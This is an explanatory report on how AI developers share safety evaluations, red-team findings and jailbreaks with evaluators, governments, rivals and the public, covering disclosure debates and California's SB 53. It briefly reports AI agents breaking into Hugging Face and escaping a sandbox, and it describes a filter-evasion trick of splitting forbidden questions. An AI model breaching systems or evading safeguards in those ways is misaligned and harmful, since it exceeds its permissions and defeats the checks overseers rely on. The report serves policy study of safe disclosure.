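# Who gets access to AI safety tools, test results and red-team findings

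## What is shared, with whom and in what form

Developers of advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test their models for dangerous abilities and for weaknesses in their safeguards. They keep most of what the tests produce to themselves but share some of it, usually in edited form, with hired testers, government institutes, rival companies, academics and the public. Who gets what depends on a mix of contracts, company policies and a few laws. In the autumn of 2026, developers and the people who test their models were still arguing about the terms.

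Developers hold safety tools, evaluation results and red-team findings. The tools are the software, test questions, filters and specially prepared models that developers use to test or protect an AI system. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold, and its result can be anything from a single percentage to a record of every answer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" more broadly, to include measurements of the organisations that run the systems. Red-team findings come from deliberate attempts to make a model or its safeguards fail. A typical finding is a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes red-teaming from expert probing, in which specialists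 try a model on tasks from their own field and rate how much it helped.

Six groups receive some of this material:

- the developer's own staff
- rival developers
- outside evaluators, meaning organisations such as the nonprofit METR that test a developer's models without belonging to it
- governments, chiefly through two testing bodies: CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department) and UK AISI (Britain's AI Security Institute)
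- independent researchers, who have no contract with the developer
- the public

The public mostly gets documents. Developers publish a system card with a model to describe its tests and safeguards; "model card" is an older name for much the same thing. A risk report is a developer's written argument about how much risk its models pose, and outsiders sometimes review it. METR (2026), for example, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 report that deals with models automating research and development. Developers often redact such documents, removing passages before others see them, but a document can also leave out details without any visible redaction. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the Anthropic report had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied substantially on non-public evidence that readers got only in summary,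 such as an internal survey of how staff used the models.

### An invented biology test

The example that follows is an illustration. The company, the test and all the numbers are made up.

A developer is about to release a model and wants to know whether it could help an untrained person grow a dangerous virus. The developer pays virologists to write 200 questions about what to do when a laboratory procedure goes wrong, each with a scoring guide. The testing team then puts the questions to both the release version and a helpful-only version, which the developer has trained to answer any request, even a harmful one. The team needs the helpful-only version because a refusal reveals very little about what information the model could provide, and someone who gets past the refusal gets that information.

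The team asks each question ten times per version because answers vary between attempts, which produces 4,000 transcripts. The helpful-only model scores 62%, compared with 40% for practising virologists, while the release version refuses nearly every question.

A filter also scores every exchange between the release version and its users for danger, from 0 to 1, and blocks anything above 0.7. Red-teamers attack this setup for two weeks and find that they can split a forbidden question into parts that each score below 0.7. The developer lowers the threshold to 0.5 and tests again. The trick now fails nine times in ten, but the filter also blocks more questions from biology students.

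The developer now holds the questions and scoring guides, the helpful-only model, the transcripts, the scores, the filter's threshold and a jailbreak that still works one time in ten. Some of these are much riskier to share than others. The 62% figure is harmless by itself, but the transcripts contain correct advice on growing a virus. The questions would stop being a useful test if they leaked, because other models could be trained on them, which is why testers keep a "held-out" set secret. The threshold and the jailbreak would be most useful to the people the filter is meant to stop.

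The biology team sees all of it. An engineer elsewhere in the company probably sees the score and the decision to release.

An outside evaluator under contract might get the helpful-only model for a week or two, a summary of the developer's scores, and permission to run its own questions. Similarly, OpenAI describes giving biology and cybersecurity testers versions with and without safety mitigations, and sharing selected results from its own tests with evaluators. A government institute might get similar access under a voluntary agreement and report any weakness to the developer. CAISI did so with two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

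A rival developer can read the system card, and may get a private warning if the splitting trick could also work on its models. An independent researcher can buy a subscription and question the release version, though the company may suspend her account before she has an answer.

The public gets a one-paragraph summary. It might state that the model scored above the expert baseline on an internal virology test, that the developer applied additional safeguards, and that red-teamers found one weakness, which the developer has addressed. Although this summary is accurate, readers can't tell from it how hard the test questions were or that the fix for the weakness works nine times in ten.

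### Who usually gets what

The table shows how often each group receives the same six materials. "Usual" means the group routinely receives the material. "Partial" means the group receives a summary or a selection, or that only some members receive the material in full. These are rough judgements, as of late 2026, about dangerous-capability tests on models whose developers keep the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) private. Individual contracts depart from them.

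| Recipient | Test questions and scoring guides | Helpful-only model | Scores | Transcripts | Safeguard settings | Working jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff (testing teams) | Usual | Usual | Usual | Usual | Usual | Usual |
| Outside evaluators | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Rare | Partial |
| Governments | Rare | Partial | Partial | Rare | Partial | Partial |
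| Rival developers | Rare | Rare | Partial | Rare | Rare | Partial |
| Independent researchers | Rare | Rare | Partial | Rare | Rare | Partial |
| The public | Rare | Rare | Partial | Rare | Rare | Rare |

The row for governments is the least certain because governments disclose little about what they receive. The Trump administration declined to produce key documents on its voluntary testing framework even after a lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

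"Partial" in the public's row can also mean that very little is published. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 model releases by nine large Chinese companies and found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%. Only nine releases had published results by launch day. SemiAnalysis counted what an outside reader could find, so the companies may have run many more tests than they published.

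Governments can publish as little detail as companies do. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), a congressional watchdog, got past the safeguards of four popular chatbots and obtained information from each that could help in an attack. In its public report, the GAO gave that result but withheld the prompts and methods, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026).

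This information could be shared differently. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed that governments should receive the widest range of material, including details of future training runs. Rival developers and independent experts would receive safety test results, incident reports and descriptions of safeguards, though developers would have to contribute information to receive any. Under this proposal, several cells marked "rare" in the table would become "partial" or better. Kolt and colleagues also concede that a technique for making a model safer can itself be a capability, so it's unclear whether rivals and experts should see it or only governments.

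### Model access, information and the right to publish

When describing access, it is useful to distinguish whether outsiders can use a model, whether they can learn how the developer built, tested and protected it, and whether they can publish what they find. Outsiders can have any one of these kinds of access without the others.

Access to the model itself conventionally has three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can ask the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model gave each possible next word, and in some schemes also lets the evaluator train the model further on their own data. White-box access lets the evaluator inspect the weights and the activations, which are the internal values the model computes while working on an answer.

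These labels are not used consistently. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count the model's raw written reasoning as black-box material, while Brundage and colleagues count it as grey-box, so two evaluators with "black-box access" may see different things. Depth of access is also separate from whether safeguards are in place. In the invented test, an evaluator with the helpful-only model is testing an unprotected system, but she can still only type prompts and read the replies.

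Testers' access can also be limited to a particular version of a model. UK AISI tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026 and found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration to verify this, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The institute's findings came from a version slightly different from the one OpenAI released.

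Developers grant access to information separately. This information covers training data, the developer's own test results, how the finished product is set up and how its safeguards work. For test results, the most limited form of disclosure that Charnock and colleagues list is a yes-or-no assurance. OpenAI, for example, once told METR only that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. The more detailed forms are full internal reports and red-team transcripts.

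An outsider can also receive detailed information without running any tests. When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, a model whose weights it planned to release publicly, it asked outside assessors to review its worst-case misuse experiments rather than repeat them. Over several weeks, OpenAI shared records of the experiments and details of the method, which it changed after the assessors commented. METR did a similar review of a pilot risk report from Anthropic in 2025, using internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees.

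Anyone who downloads an open-weight model such as gpt-oss has permanent white-box access to it, but may know almost nothing about its training data.

Evaluators can see much more than they are free to publish. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 require assessors to get written approval before publishing their work, and they treat the outputs of unreleased models as OpenAI's confidential information. If the outside evaluator in the invented test had signed such terms, she could establish that the helpful-only model coaches beginners better than a virologist does, but she would need the developer's permission to say so. The independent researcher with her subscription has far less information, but she isn't bound by such a contract.

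More access does not always bring more freedom to publish. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers that Anthropic is developing for its evaluators. In the lowest tier, evaluators on narrow assignments need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, works on these terms. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and may publish without approval, but Anthropic can still require redactions, which they may challenge in public. METR, in the top tier, has access close to an employee's and publication rights much like those of the middle tier.

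METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) begins with a statement that, except where the text notes otherwise, nothing redacted was important to METR's conclusions. Readers cannot check this themselves, but METR had seen the redacted passages.

### From invited testers to embedded evaluators

OpenAI has let outside organisations test early versions of its models since it launched GPT-4 in March 2023. According to Kolt and colleagues, leading developers promised the US government later that year to report their systems' capabilities and limitations, some promised the British government early access to models, and an executive order from President Biden, since revoked, required developers to report the results of red-team tests on the largest models. Voluntary testing agreements with CAISI and UK AISI followed. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR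 access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study. Pressure for outside scrutiny grew after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon agreed to something similar. The same month, Kelly (2026) relayed reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that UK AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models. As late as 5 October both companies were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed people in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. Ten days later,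 Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, promising them "deep access" to its internal systems, as quoted in IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of firms but judged that the terms still fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

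## The reasons for withholding results, and the case against them

The dispute over what evaluators may publish is partly about whether publishing test results does more harm than good. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, list the harms that sceptics of openness fear, including damage to public safety, system security, trade secrets and data privacy. Test designers also worry that models will be trained on published questions. These reasons vary in strength, and while most of them support keeping some material from the public, few support keeping it from everyone.

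### Help to attackers

An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. A red-team report on a model's knowledge of biology might contain a working jailbreak, a list of the laboratory steps that the model explains well, and an account of which viruses worried the testers most, any of which an attacker could use. Even a report without instructions can do harm by pointing attackers to an idea they hadn't considered, a risk specialists call an attention hazard. Publication is also permanent, whereas a developer that withholds a result can still publish it later.

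The standard reply comes from computer security, whose researchers have argued for decades against "security by obscurity", meaning reliance on attackers not knowing how a system works. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy stole its design. Hall and colleagues concede that hiding a well-built system makes an attacker's work harder, but they object to secrecy as the main protection. Secrecy gives the owner false confidence, and an attacker may find a flaw even if nobody publishes it. Publishing a flaw also helps other builders avoid the same mistake. Security researchers don't usually publish everything at once, though. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw tells the vendor privately, waits for a fix and then publishes.

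Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argued that AI researchers had borrowed the case for openness from debates over software flaws without checking whether it suited their field. In 2019 OpenAI had delayed releasing the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics answered with two points familiar from the software debates, that attackers could easily build their own version and that defenders needed the model to study the threat.

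In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, whether publication favours attackers or defenders varies by field. It depends partly on whether each side would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether each side can use it. Publication matters most to people who are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it. Defenders also need an effective fix to exist, enough people to work on it, and an easy way to get it to everyone at risk.

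Software flaws do well by these measures. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. Nuclear engineering does worse still, since a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

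Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI misuse was often harder to fix than a software flaw because it exploits ordinary social habits. When criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, they relied on people recognising each other by voice, which no software update can change. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would be bad for security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They left out every other benefit of publication, including holding laboratories to account.

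Their framework was about research papers, and it gives different answers for different kinds of test result. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can fix a jailbreak for all users at once, so there's a good case for publishing the jailbreak afterwards if the fix works. Nobody can do the same for an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded. A finding that a model can coach a beginner through growing a virus is even riskier to publish, because defending against the virus takes physical measures such as vaccines, which can take years to develop and still don't exist for some viruses. A bare test score, on the other hand, gives an attacker very little help.

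AI has since made coordinated disclosure less reliable even for ordinary software. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) argue that it works only if attackers don't already know the flaw, if the vendor can patch it before somebody else finds it, and if users install the patch before attackers can use it to work out an attack. AI agents can now find flaws cheaply, and the time from patch to working attack has fallen from days or weeks to hours. This weakens the case for secrecy, because attackers are more likely to find the flaw themselves, but it also means that a private warning gives defenders less time. Landolt and colleagues propose giving defenders new models before anyone else.

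Both sides sound more confident than the evidence warrants. Landolt and colleagues cite one study, Rescorla's of ordinary software, which found no clear statistical evidence that finding and disclosing flaws substantially improves software quality. Shevlane and Dafoe reasoned from analogies and called their own analysis preliminary.

### Spoiled tests, trade secrets, security and privacy

Suppose that the 200 questions in the invented biology test leaked and a new model trained on 60 of them. If the model could otherwise answer half the questions, it would get those 60 right plus 70 of the remaining 140, so it would score 65% instead of 50% and look more dangerous than it was. A leaked test of safeguards could cause a worse error by making a model look safer than it was. A model trained on a published list of forbidden requests might refuse those requests as written but answer them when they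 were reworded.

This is a good reason to keep questions and answers secret, but not to withhold the scores, the scoring method or the results of the human experts used for comparison. A developer can also publish a few sample questions, remove them from the test, and let outside testers work with the rest under contract.

Protecting trade secrets is a broader reason for withholding results. A detailed test report can reveal how a company trained its model and what its next product will do, and competitors can copy good work without paying for it. Kolt and colleagues take this concern seriously but think developers can usually separate the safety information from the rest. Their example is an incident report that describes the dangerous use and omits the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data. Brundage and colleagues add that companies routinely show sensitive information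 to financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers (specialists a company hires to break into its systems).

Developers may also withhold results for reasons other than competition. Kolt and colleagues list damage to reputation and legal liability as separate obstacles to reporting. A developer with an embarrassing result has an incentive to call it proprietary, and outsiders who haven't seen it can't tell whether that is true.

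The developer's own security is a stronger reason for withholding, at least for some material. Kolt and colleagues list cybersecurity information that developers might report, including the locations of the data centres used for training and known vulnerabilities in software the developer relies on, which would be very useful to a thief. Kolt and colleagues would send those items only to governments, but their stated reason is to keep commercially sensitive information from competitors. Someone who stole a model's weights could remove its safeguards, so a break-in would endanger the public as well as the company.

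Kerckhoffs' principle does little to answer this, because it concerns designs, and even a well-designed system needs secret passwords. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss a distinction drawn by the legal scholar Peter Swire. An army keeps the locations of its landmines secret because it has little to learn from outsiders, whereas people who publish software code get corrections in return. The general design of a safeguard seems closer to the software, because outsiders regularly find weaknesses that its makers missed, while the access controls at a data centre are closer to the landmines.

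Users' privacy matters most when the evidence consists of real conversations. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and debts, and a transcript can identify its author even with the name removed. Privacy is therefore a serious obstacle to publishing incident logs or records of attempted misuse, but much less of one to publishing the results of tests before release, in which hired testers or automated scripts usually write the prompts. Even with real conversations, developers can publish totals or let an outside reviewer analyse the records on the company's premises. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive to share, though readers would have to trust the summary.

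### The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) attempts to turn these considerations into rules for one field. The Forum, an industry body funded by AI developers, consulted biology experts, but the tiers reflect its member companies' preliminary thinking, so the companies that hold the results also drafted the rules for releasing them.

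The rules are deliberately cautious and allow information to move to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that this will not create a hazard. The table separates items that normally stay in their tier from those that can change tier depending on the test result.

| Tier | Recipients | Items that normally stay | Items that can change tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Anyone | Research question; scientific domain; general methods; methods and results for public benchmarks; profile of participants; limitations | Models tested; sample tasks; method of analysis; main findings |
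| 2. Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors, third-party facilitators | Detailed methods | Full threat models; detailed analysis of results; enhancements to the model |
| 3. Private | The developer and others who need the information to protect against the risk, such as national security bodies | Training data; private datasets | Specific weaknesses of a model |

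A benchmark is a standard set of test questions. A threat model describes who might attack, by what route and with what resources. Enhancements are techniques that testers use to bring out a model's full ability, such as extra software tools or further training. Many of the experts wanted developers to publish these techniques, but there wasn't enough agreement to put them in the public tier.

Eight of the 18 items can change tier. A sample task is normally published with hazardous details, such as the name of the virus, blanked out, but a task that can't be made safe this way goes to trusted readers or stays private. A weakness in a model is kept private at first and can be shared more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. By comparison, software vendors usually get 90 days before a flaw in their product is made public.

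Even a study's main finding can be too sensitive to publish if it confirms a specific new biological threat or a weakness that attackers can exploit. For example, a one-sentence finding might be that a named model gave correct advice on making a particular virus spread more easily, and that its safeguards didn't intervene. The sentence would contain no instructions, but an attacker who read it would know which model to use and what to ask about, and could skip the months of trial and error needed to learn that the approach works.

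The rules are least clear about released models with serious weaknesses. The Frontier Model Forum recommends naming a model that is already public, so that outside experts can help fix the problem, but the same document advises against publishing that a particular model has a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. A released model with such a weakness falls under both recommendations.

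How much detail to publish also depends on what the developer is claiming. Some experts think a developer should show more of its evidence when it claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need that evidence to check the claim and it contains less that attackers could misuse. When a model has crossed a danger threshold, they think the developer could publish little more than an overall risk level. Both recommendations are reasonable, but together they mean the public learns least about the most dangerous models.

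### What silence reveals

A reader might treat every thin report as a bad sign. Economists have a well-known argument that this is the right response, and that it should make silence useless for hiding bad results. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, and Sanford Grossman, in a paper of the same year, each made this argument for a seller who knows a product's quality. In Milgrom's version, the seller can withhold facts but cannot lie about them. Buyers assume that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the seller does best by disclosing everything.

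For example, five developers each have a different safety level, from 1 (the worst) to 5 (the best). Each wants observers to rate it as highly as possible. Observers know the five levels but not which developer has which, and they give any silent developer the average level of all the silent ones.

If no developer publishes, each is rated 3, the average, so the developers at levels 4 and 5 gain by publishing. The average of the remaining three is then 2, so the developer at level 3 publishes too. That lowers the average to 1.5, so the developer at level 2 publishes. Only the developer at level 1 stays silent, and everyone can infer its level from its silence.

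Now suppose that publishing sets a developer back by the equivalent of 1.2 levels, perhaps through staff time, lost secrets or help to attackers. Level 5 still publishes, because 5 minus 1.2 is 3.8, which is more than the 3 it would get by staying silent. The four silent developers then average 2.5, so level 4 also publishes, for 2.8. Level 3 would get only 1.8 by publishing, less than the silent average of 2, so it stays silent along with levels 1 and 2. Observers can no longer tell a mediocre developer from the worst one.

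The outcome also depends on what observers expect. If they were used to seeing level 3 developers publish, they would assume that a silent developer was a 1 or a 2 and rate it 1.5. A level 3 developer would then prefer to publish and get 1.8. The cost of publishing is the same as before, but once level 3 developers are in the habit of publishing, they have a reason to continue.

The argument depends on assumptions that fit AI tests poorly. Milgrom assumed that buyers could check the seller's facts and whether the seller had reported all of them. Readers of a system card can't check either, because they don't have the questions or the helpful-only model and don't know how many other tests the developer ran. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows whether a company has softened or withheld negative findings. Milgrom also considered buyers who can absorb only a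 limited number of facts. The seller then reports the best ones, and sensible buyers assume that the rest are no better than the worst fact reported. Readers could treat the selected results in a system card the same way, but they would first need to know what the developer had left out.

Observers also have to be suspicious enough of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a simple game where one player could disclose information to another or withhold it. The players with information disclosed what was favourable and withheld what wasn't, and many receivers weren't sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of safety reports rarely get such feedback, because withheld results rarely come out. Regulators and professional evaluators may be harder to fool than laboratory players, but the experiment doesn't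 show by how much.

Even a developer may not know how safe its model is. A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose product tests are sometimes inconclusive. When the seller learns that the product is poor, it says nothing, and buyers can't tell whether it is hiding a bad result or has only an inconclusive one.

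Forcing developers to publish doesn't necessarily solve this, because a developer can choose not to test. In the example above, a developer that doesn't know its level and must publish whatever it finds can expect a 3 from testing. If observers also give untested developers a 3, the developer gains nothing by paying for the test. Kolt and colleagues similarly warn that a legal duty to disclose results could deter some developers from testing rigorously. A duty to publish therefore also requires a duty to test.

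Finally, the argument depends on everyone agreeing on what counts as good news. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) is about firms that are unsure what their audience wants and may prefer to say nothing. A high score on a hacking test could attract customers who need a model for security work but alarm a regulator.

Attackers can draw conclusions from silence too. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) includes a small theoretical game in which an AI system knows whether a defender is strong or weak and can publish proof. The AI has an incentive to publish when the defender is strong, because the attacker will then stay away. Silence therefore suggests weakness, and the defender does worse on average than if the AI had known nothing. The AI could prevent this by committing in advance to reveal nothing in either case.

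The Frontier Model Forum's movable items may have the same drawback. If developers normally name the model they tested and omit the name only when the model is vulnerable, a missing name suggests a vulnerability. A developer could avoid this by deciding before the test what it will publish, whatever the result, but then it couldn't prove that a safe model is safe.

### Reporting to governments first

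A developer can reduce the drawbacks of disclosure by choosing who reads the report. Kolt and colleagues apply this idea in their proposal to give governments the widest range of information. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, where two of the co-authors were also based, so this proposal too comes partly from inside the industry.

For biology, only governments would learn which biological data a developer had used in training and how it had tuned the model for biological work. Governments, rival developers and independent experts would all receive the results of dangerous-capability tests, including whether a model could guide someone through making a controlled agent from start to finish. They would also receive details of the red-teaming, such as the testers' skills and any extra training given to the model. Much of this resembles the Forum's middle tier, except for the condition that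 rivals must contribute information to receive any.

The proposal also addresses developers' more self-interested reasons for withholding results. Reports to rivals and experts could omit the developer's name, although readers might guess it from the tests. Governments would receive the named version. Developers could pay a deposit on joining and get it back in instalments as long as they reported in good faith. If reporting became compulsory, the law could protect developers from liability arising from their reports and punish those who misreported.

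Governments would need to earn this trust. Kolt and colleagues want recipients that can keep secrets, understand the material, act on it and remain impartial. They expect different agencies to handle different subjects, and suggest developers might tell only some agencies about the most dangerous abilities. They also acknowledge that spies could intercept the reports, officials could misuse them, and governments may lack the capacity to respond. Impartiality may be the hardest condition to meet, because a government that wants its country's companies to win may not want to publicise their failures.

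This scheme does not give the public the results. If a government receives a worrying report and does nothing, voters may never hear of it. The Trump administration has refused to release key documents about its testing framework, which suggests that this is a realistic concern. Brundage and colleagues propose instead that independent auditors read the confidential material and publish their conclusions, with full reports going to company boards and, in some cases, regulators. Several of the co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI models themselves and so have an interest in the outcome. Still, published conclusions would give the public some information, which a confidential report to an official does not.

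### When the missing detail decides the question

These compromises all assume that a developer can remove the dangerous details from a report without removing the evidence for its conclusion. Sometimes this is impossible. Suppose testers find that a model can correctly guide a beginner through every stage of making a virus except one, and the developer releases the model on the grounds that a beginner would get stuck at that stage.

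Whether this is a good decision depends on the stage. The model is dangerous if any laboratory technician could help with that stage, and much less dangerous if the stage requires equipment that only a few institutes own. Readers can't judge the decision without knowing the stage, but an attacker who knew it would know what help to look for.

The difficulty extends to what a developer means by "safe". In computer security, a threat model sets out which attacks a system doesn't protect against, and Hall and colleagues consider these gaps as important as the protections. Under the Forum's tiers, the public doesn't see full threat models. A developer following them could announce that its safeguards are adequate without making clear which threats they protect against.

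The best available answer is probably to show the missing detail to an outside specialist and let her publish her judgement. Without naming the stage, she could say whether the developer's argument depends on the detail, how confident she is in the argument and what would change her mind. Her judgement would be more credible if a second specialist independently read the same material and agreed. It would be much less credible if the developer could edit it, which is one reason evaluators and developers fight over who approves reports. Outside review is also the main protection against a developer that calls a result hazardous when it is only embarrassing.

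Some findings become safer to publish over time. A jailbreak loses most of its value to attackers once the developer has fixed it, so the public can eventually see what the testers found. But if a test reveals a missing step in making a virus, publishing that step remains dangerous for as long as the method works, and the public may never be able to check whether the developer was right to release the model.

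## What developers publish and report, by choice and by law

Developers choose most of what they publish about their tests. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish certain safety documents and report some serious incidents to the state. New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed their own rules. These laws rely heavily on documents that companies were already writing voluntarily, so the vagueness of those documents carries over into the law.

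### How to read a system card or a risk report

A test score in a system card means little by itself. Readers also need to know how the developer ran the test, what score would have called for stronger safeguards, and how well the safeguards worked. ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from the Canadian member of an international network of government testing bodies, recommends that anyone who reports an evaluation should disclose at least:

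- the purpose of the test and the kind of use it represents
- the method, including how the evaluator scored the answers
- the version of the model and its settings
- the uncertainty in the result and the limits on what it shows
- any conflict of interest

The public summary in the invented biology test falls well short of this list. Readers learn that the model beat the expert baseline, but not by how much. They aren't told that the score came from the helpful-only version, which customers can't use, nor whether the test was about beginners or trained scientists.

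The summary also gives no measure of uncertainty. A score on 200 questions is an estimate of how the model would do on all the similar questions the virologists could have written. The usual measure is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true figure in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the test. In the Canadian guide's example, a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, and the range is 74% to 89%. Another model that scored 87 might therefore be no better.

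The invented model scored 62% on 200 questions, so the range extends about 7 percentage points either way and stays well above the virologists' 40%. With only 20 questions, the range would extend about 21 points either way, and the model's lead could be luck, particularly since the virologists' score is uncertain too. A reader who knows only that the model beat the experts can't tell which case applies.

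A better summary could still be short:

> We gave 200 unpublished questions about failed virology experiments to a version of the model trained not to refuse. It scored 62% (margin of error 7 points), compared with 40% for practising virologists. The release version refuses nearly all of these questions. Our testers found a way past its filter, and the method still works about one time in ten after our fix.

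This version leaves out everything that shouldn't be public under the guide, including the questions and the splitting trick. The last sentence is debatable because attackers could learn from it that a working method exists, but without it a reader would probably assume the fix was complete.

The guide distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer of the tested model. These are close to the Frontier Model Forum's tiers, but the guide reverses the Forum's default by telling evaluators to share as much as they can and to withhold specific dangerous items.

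Risk reports are harder to check than system cards because they are arguments, and some of their evidence doesn't come from tests. To judge the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 report, for example, a reader would need to know what the company asked, how many people answered and whether those people had reasons to exaggerate.

### Rating companies' safety frameworks

A developer's safety framework is its policy for identifying, testing and limiting catastrophic risks. In a good one, the company commits in advance to how it will respond to a bad test result. For example, the invented developer could have promised that if its model beat practising virologists, its safeguards would stop at least 95% of attempts to get around them. Readers could then see that a fix that stops only 90% of attempts isn't good enough.

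Real frameworks are seldom that specific. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

The researchers, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. The gap was widest in governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them.

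| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best practice on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Companies also often wrote that they "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, without making clear who would make the final decision, so it is very hard to tell whether a company has broken such a commitment.

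Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do, and checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. Their criteria came from a framework that three of the co-authors had helped to propose. They accept that a young industry may naturally score low when measured against industries with decades of practice. The finding that companies fall far short of one another's best practices is more persuasive than the absolute scores, because it doesn't depend on comparing AI with older industries.

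The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes a broader index twice a year that covers companies' conduct as well as their frameworks. One edition had 33 indicators in six areas, according to Stelling and colleagues. In the edition current in July 2026, the institute rated nine companies. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain danger levels, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

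A company can legitimately make such changes because it has learned something, but they are suspicious if it has only come closer to a limit it set for itself. Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions had weakened commitments without a clear justification. Outsiders can't easily tell which kind of change they are seeing unless the company explains it, as California now requires.

### What California's SB 53 requires

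Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. A year earlier he had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down.

The statute, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

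A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the developer's danger thresholds, its use of outside assessors, the security of its unreleased models, and the risks of using its models internally. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish a justification for any material change within 30 days.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card that contains this information is enough. The statute sets no minimum level of detail, so the vague paragraph from the invented biology test might comply if the company added a sentence or two about outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework.

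Companies may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify what they removed, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted text for five years. This is stricter than voluntary practice because a company can't remove a passage without saying so. However, the rule doesn't cover details that the company never wrote down.

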